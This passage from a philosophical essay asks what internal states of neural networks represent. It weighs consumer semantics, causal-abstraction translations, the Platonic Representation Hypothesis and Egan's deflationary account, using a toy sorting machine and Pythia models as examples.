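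Adding a consumer condition doesn't automatically solve this problem. Changing m changes the bin, so m passes a simple test for use. We could instead group together all the patterns that the consumer responds to in the same way. The output unit responds in the same way to red and blue squares, although m is +1 for one and −1 for the other, so it is responding to shape. This works for the sorting machine, but the later layers of a large network probably respond at least slightly differently to almost every pattern, which would leave nearly as many groups as inputs. Under consumer semantics, the random Pythia models have no content because their parts have no functions. For a trained model, however, we need to know which vehicles there are before we can use consumer semantics to determine what they represent.

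One reply is to allow only linear translations, which can't multiply h1 by h2. The experiments give this some support. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the best linear translation improved roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex one was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction formally. Linear translations also sometimes did better than the model itself, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear translations would miss.

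A more promising reply appeals to new cases. If the sorting machine is given a colourless object, c is 0, so m and m·c are both 0 whatever the object's shape. The values in the strange algorithm then no longer indicate shape, but the machine still sends squares left. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues' translations scored low on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, accept that lax rules for translation may allow too many claims about representation, and they think the problem is best worked out by studying generalisation and prediction. The reply explains well what was wrong with the strange algorithm. But two translations could still predict every new case equally well, so generalisation may reduce the number of candidates without leaving exactly one.

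### When models resemble one another

Agreement between networks might settle what a state represents when studying a single network can't. If models with different designs and training data all organise their states in the same way, the structure of the world seems a natural explanation. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reported that larger and more capable models resemble one another more closely, even when one works with text and another with pictures, and suggested that they are all approaching the structure of a single underlying reality.

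For each pair of inputs, such as Paris and Lyon, their measure compares how similar the two resulting patterns are in one model with how similar they are in the other. It doesn't take into account what any pattern represents. Landau and Keren object that such a measure can't solve the disjunction problem, because two models may share a structure even if nothing determines what it represents in either model. They add that the evidence also fits a more modest hypothesis, that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

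The sorting machine supports their objection. The machines trained to sort by weight and by shape can have identical connection weights, so their states are perfectly aligned, yet on consumer semantics h1 means "heavy" in one and "square" in the other. We can also reverse the sign of h1 for every object. The similarity of two objects, measured by multiplying their h1 values, stays the same because the two reversed signs cancel, but an unchanged output unit would now put every training object in the wrong bin. The measure leaves out the relation between a state and its consumer, which ability-based accounts treat as decisive.

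In 2026, Gröger and colleagues introduced a correction for accidental similarities that also weakens the evidence for convergence. Some local agreement between models survived the correction, which led them to propose a more modest "Aristotelian" view. According to Landau and Keren's account of this work, models may converge on local structures that matter for their tasks. They take the result as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. The result does show how easily a correlation can mislead, but accidental correlation is a different problem, which better statistics can fix. The disjunction problem would remain even if every correlation were real.

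A defender of the hypothesis can answer that text and pictures have little in common except the world they come from. If a text model and an image model both group the same animals together, the animals themselves probably explain the match. This is a reasonable argument that both models carry information about animals, but it doesn't show that either model uses this information in a way that makes its states about animals. Landau and Keren suggest that researchers should instead compare what the states do when models carry out particular tasks.

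### Content as a gloss

All these attempts assume that there is a correct answer to what P represents. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, rejects this assumption but doesn't deny that representations exist. She thinks that vehicles are real, as genes are. They are physical structures with causal roles, and experiments can show that a theory is wrong about them. Theorists choose the vehicles' contents, partly to suit what they want to explain.

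Someone who wants to understand the frog's place in its environment will probably say that the signal represents a fly. Someone who wants to know how its visual system works may prefer "small, dark, moving thing". Egan thinks that neither is the one true content. Her "theory proper" describes the internal states, the computations that link them, and how the states vary with things outside. It can explain the frog's successes and failures without mentioning content. Content belongs to a "gloss" that connects this theory to the ability we wanted to understand and helps us keep track of what is going on.

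A state can represent share prices only if it tracks them and the system uses it suitably, so the choice of content isn't arbitrary. But the facts may allow several choices. We could say that P represents a word when explaining how a model continues a sentence, and a city when explaining why its travel advice is good. Similarly, h1 could represent squareness for the engineer who repairs the network and heaviness for the manager of the factory. Whether h1 misrepresents the hollow, light square would then depend on who is giving the explanation and what they are explaining.

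Egan's view is attractive for networks because it lets researchers use the word "represents" without first settling the philosophy. However, it requires definite vehicles. If different autoencoders divide the same activations into different features, and several translations fit the same network, then our purposes may influence the choice of vehicles as well. Paulo and Belrose come close to saying this about features. Egan could reply that only structures that help produce the ability count as vehicles, but researchers would still have to identify those structures.

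Realists often appeal to two requirements that William Ramsey places on theories of mental representation: content should be causally relevant to what a state does, and a theory shouldn't explain representation away. Egan takes the first to mean that a state's content should explain the role the state plays. She rejects it because, on her view, theorists assign a content to highlight part of the causal role the state already has, so the content can't explain that role. Against the second, she argues that successful reductions often seem to leave something out. Biochemistry doesn't mention a vital force, but we still think it explains life.

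A realist does better to appeal to the system's history. On Shea's theory, the processes that stabilised a system's behaviour determine which outcomes count as successes, whatever anyone now wants to explain. If engineers trained the sorting machine to sort by weight, then putting the hollow square on the left was a mistake, even for an engineer who only cares about shapes. Egan accepts that such histories exist, but doubts that they are always what matters, for instance when we want to know how a mechanism works now. The realist can say that h1 really responds to shape and that training really kept it because of weight, and that our interests only determine which of these facts we mention. Egan also treats both as facts, so the two views are quite close. They still disagree about whether either fact is enough to give h1 a content.

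The realist can also point out that a researcher who assigns a content to P has purposes and understands words, and that these states have contents too. If their contents depended on another theorist's purposes, the explanation would never end. If they don't, then some states have contents that nobody assigned, and the realist can ask why P couldn't be one of them. Egan claims only to describe how theories of cognition use content, not to give a general account of representation, so she can leave the researcher's own thoughts to another theory. But that theory would have to explain how a state can have a content without a gloss.
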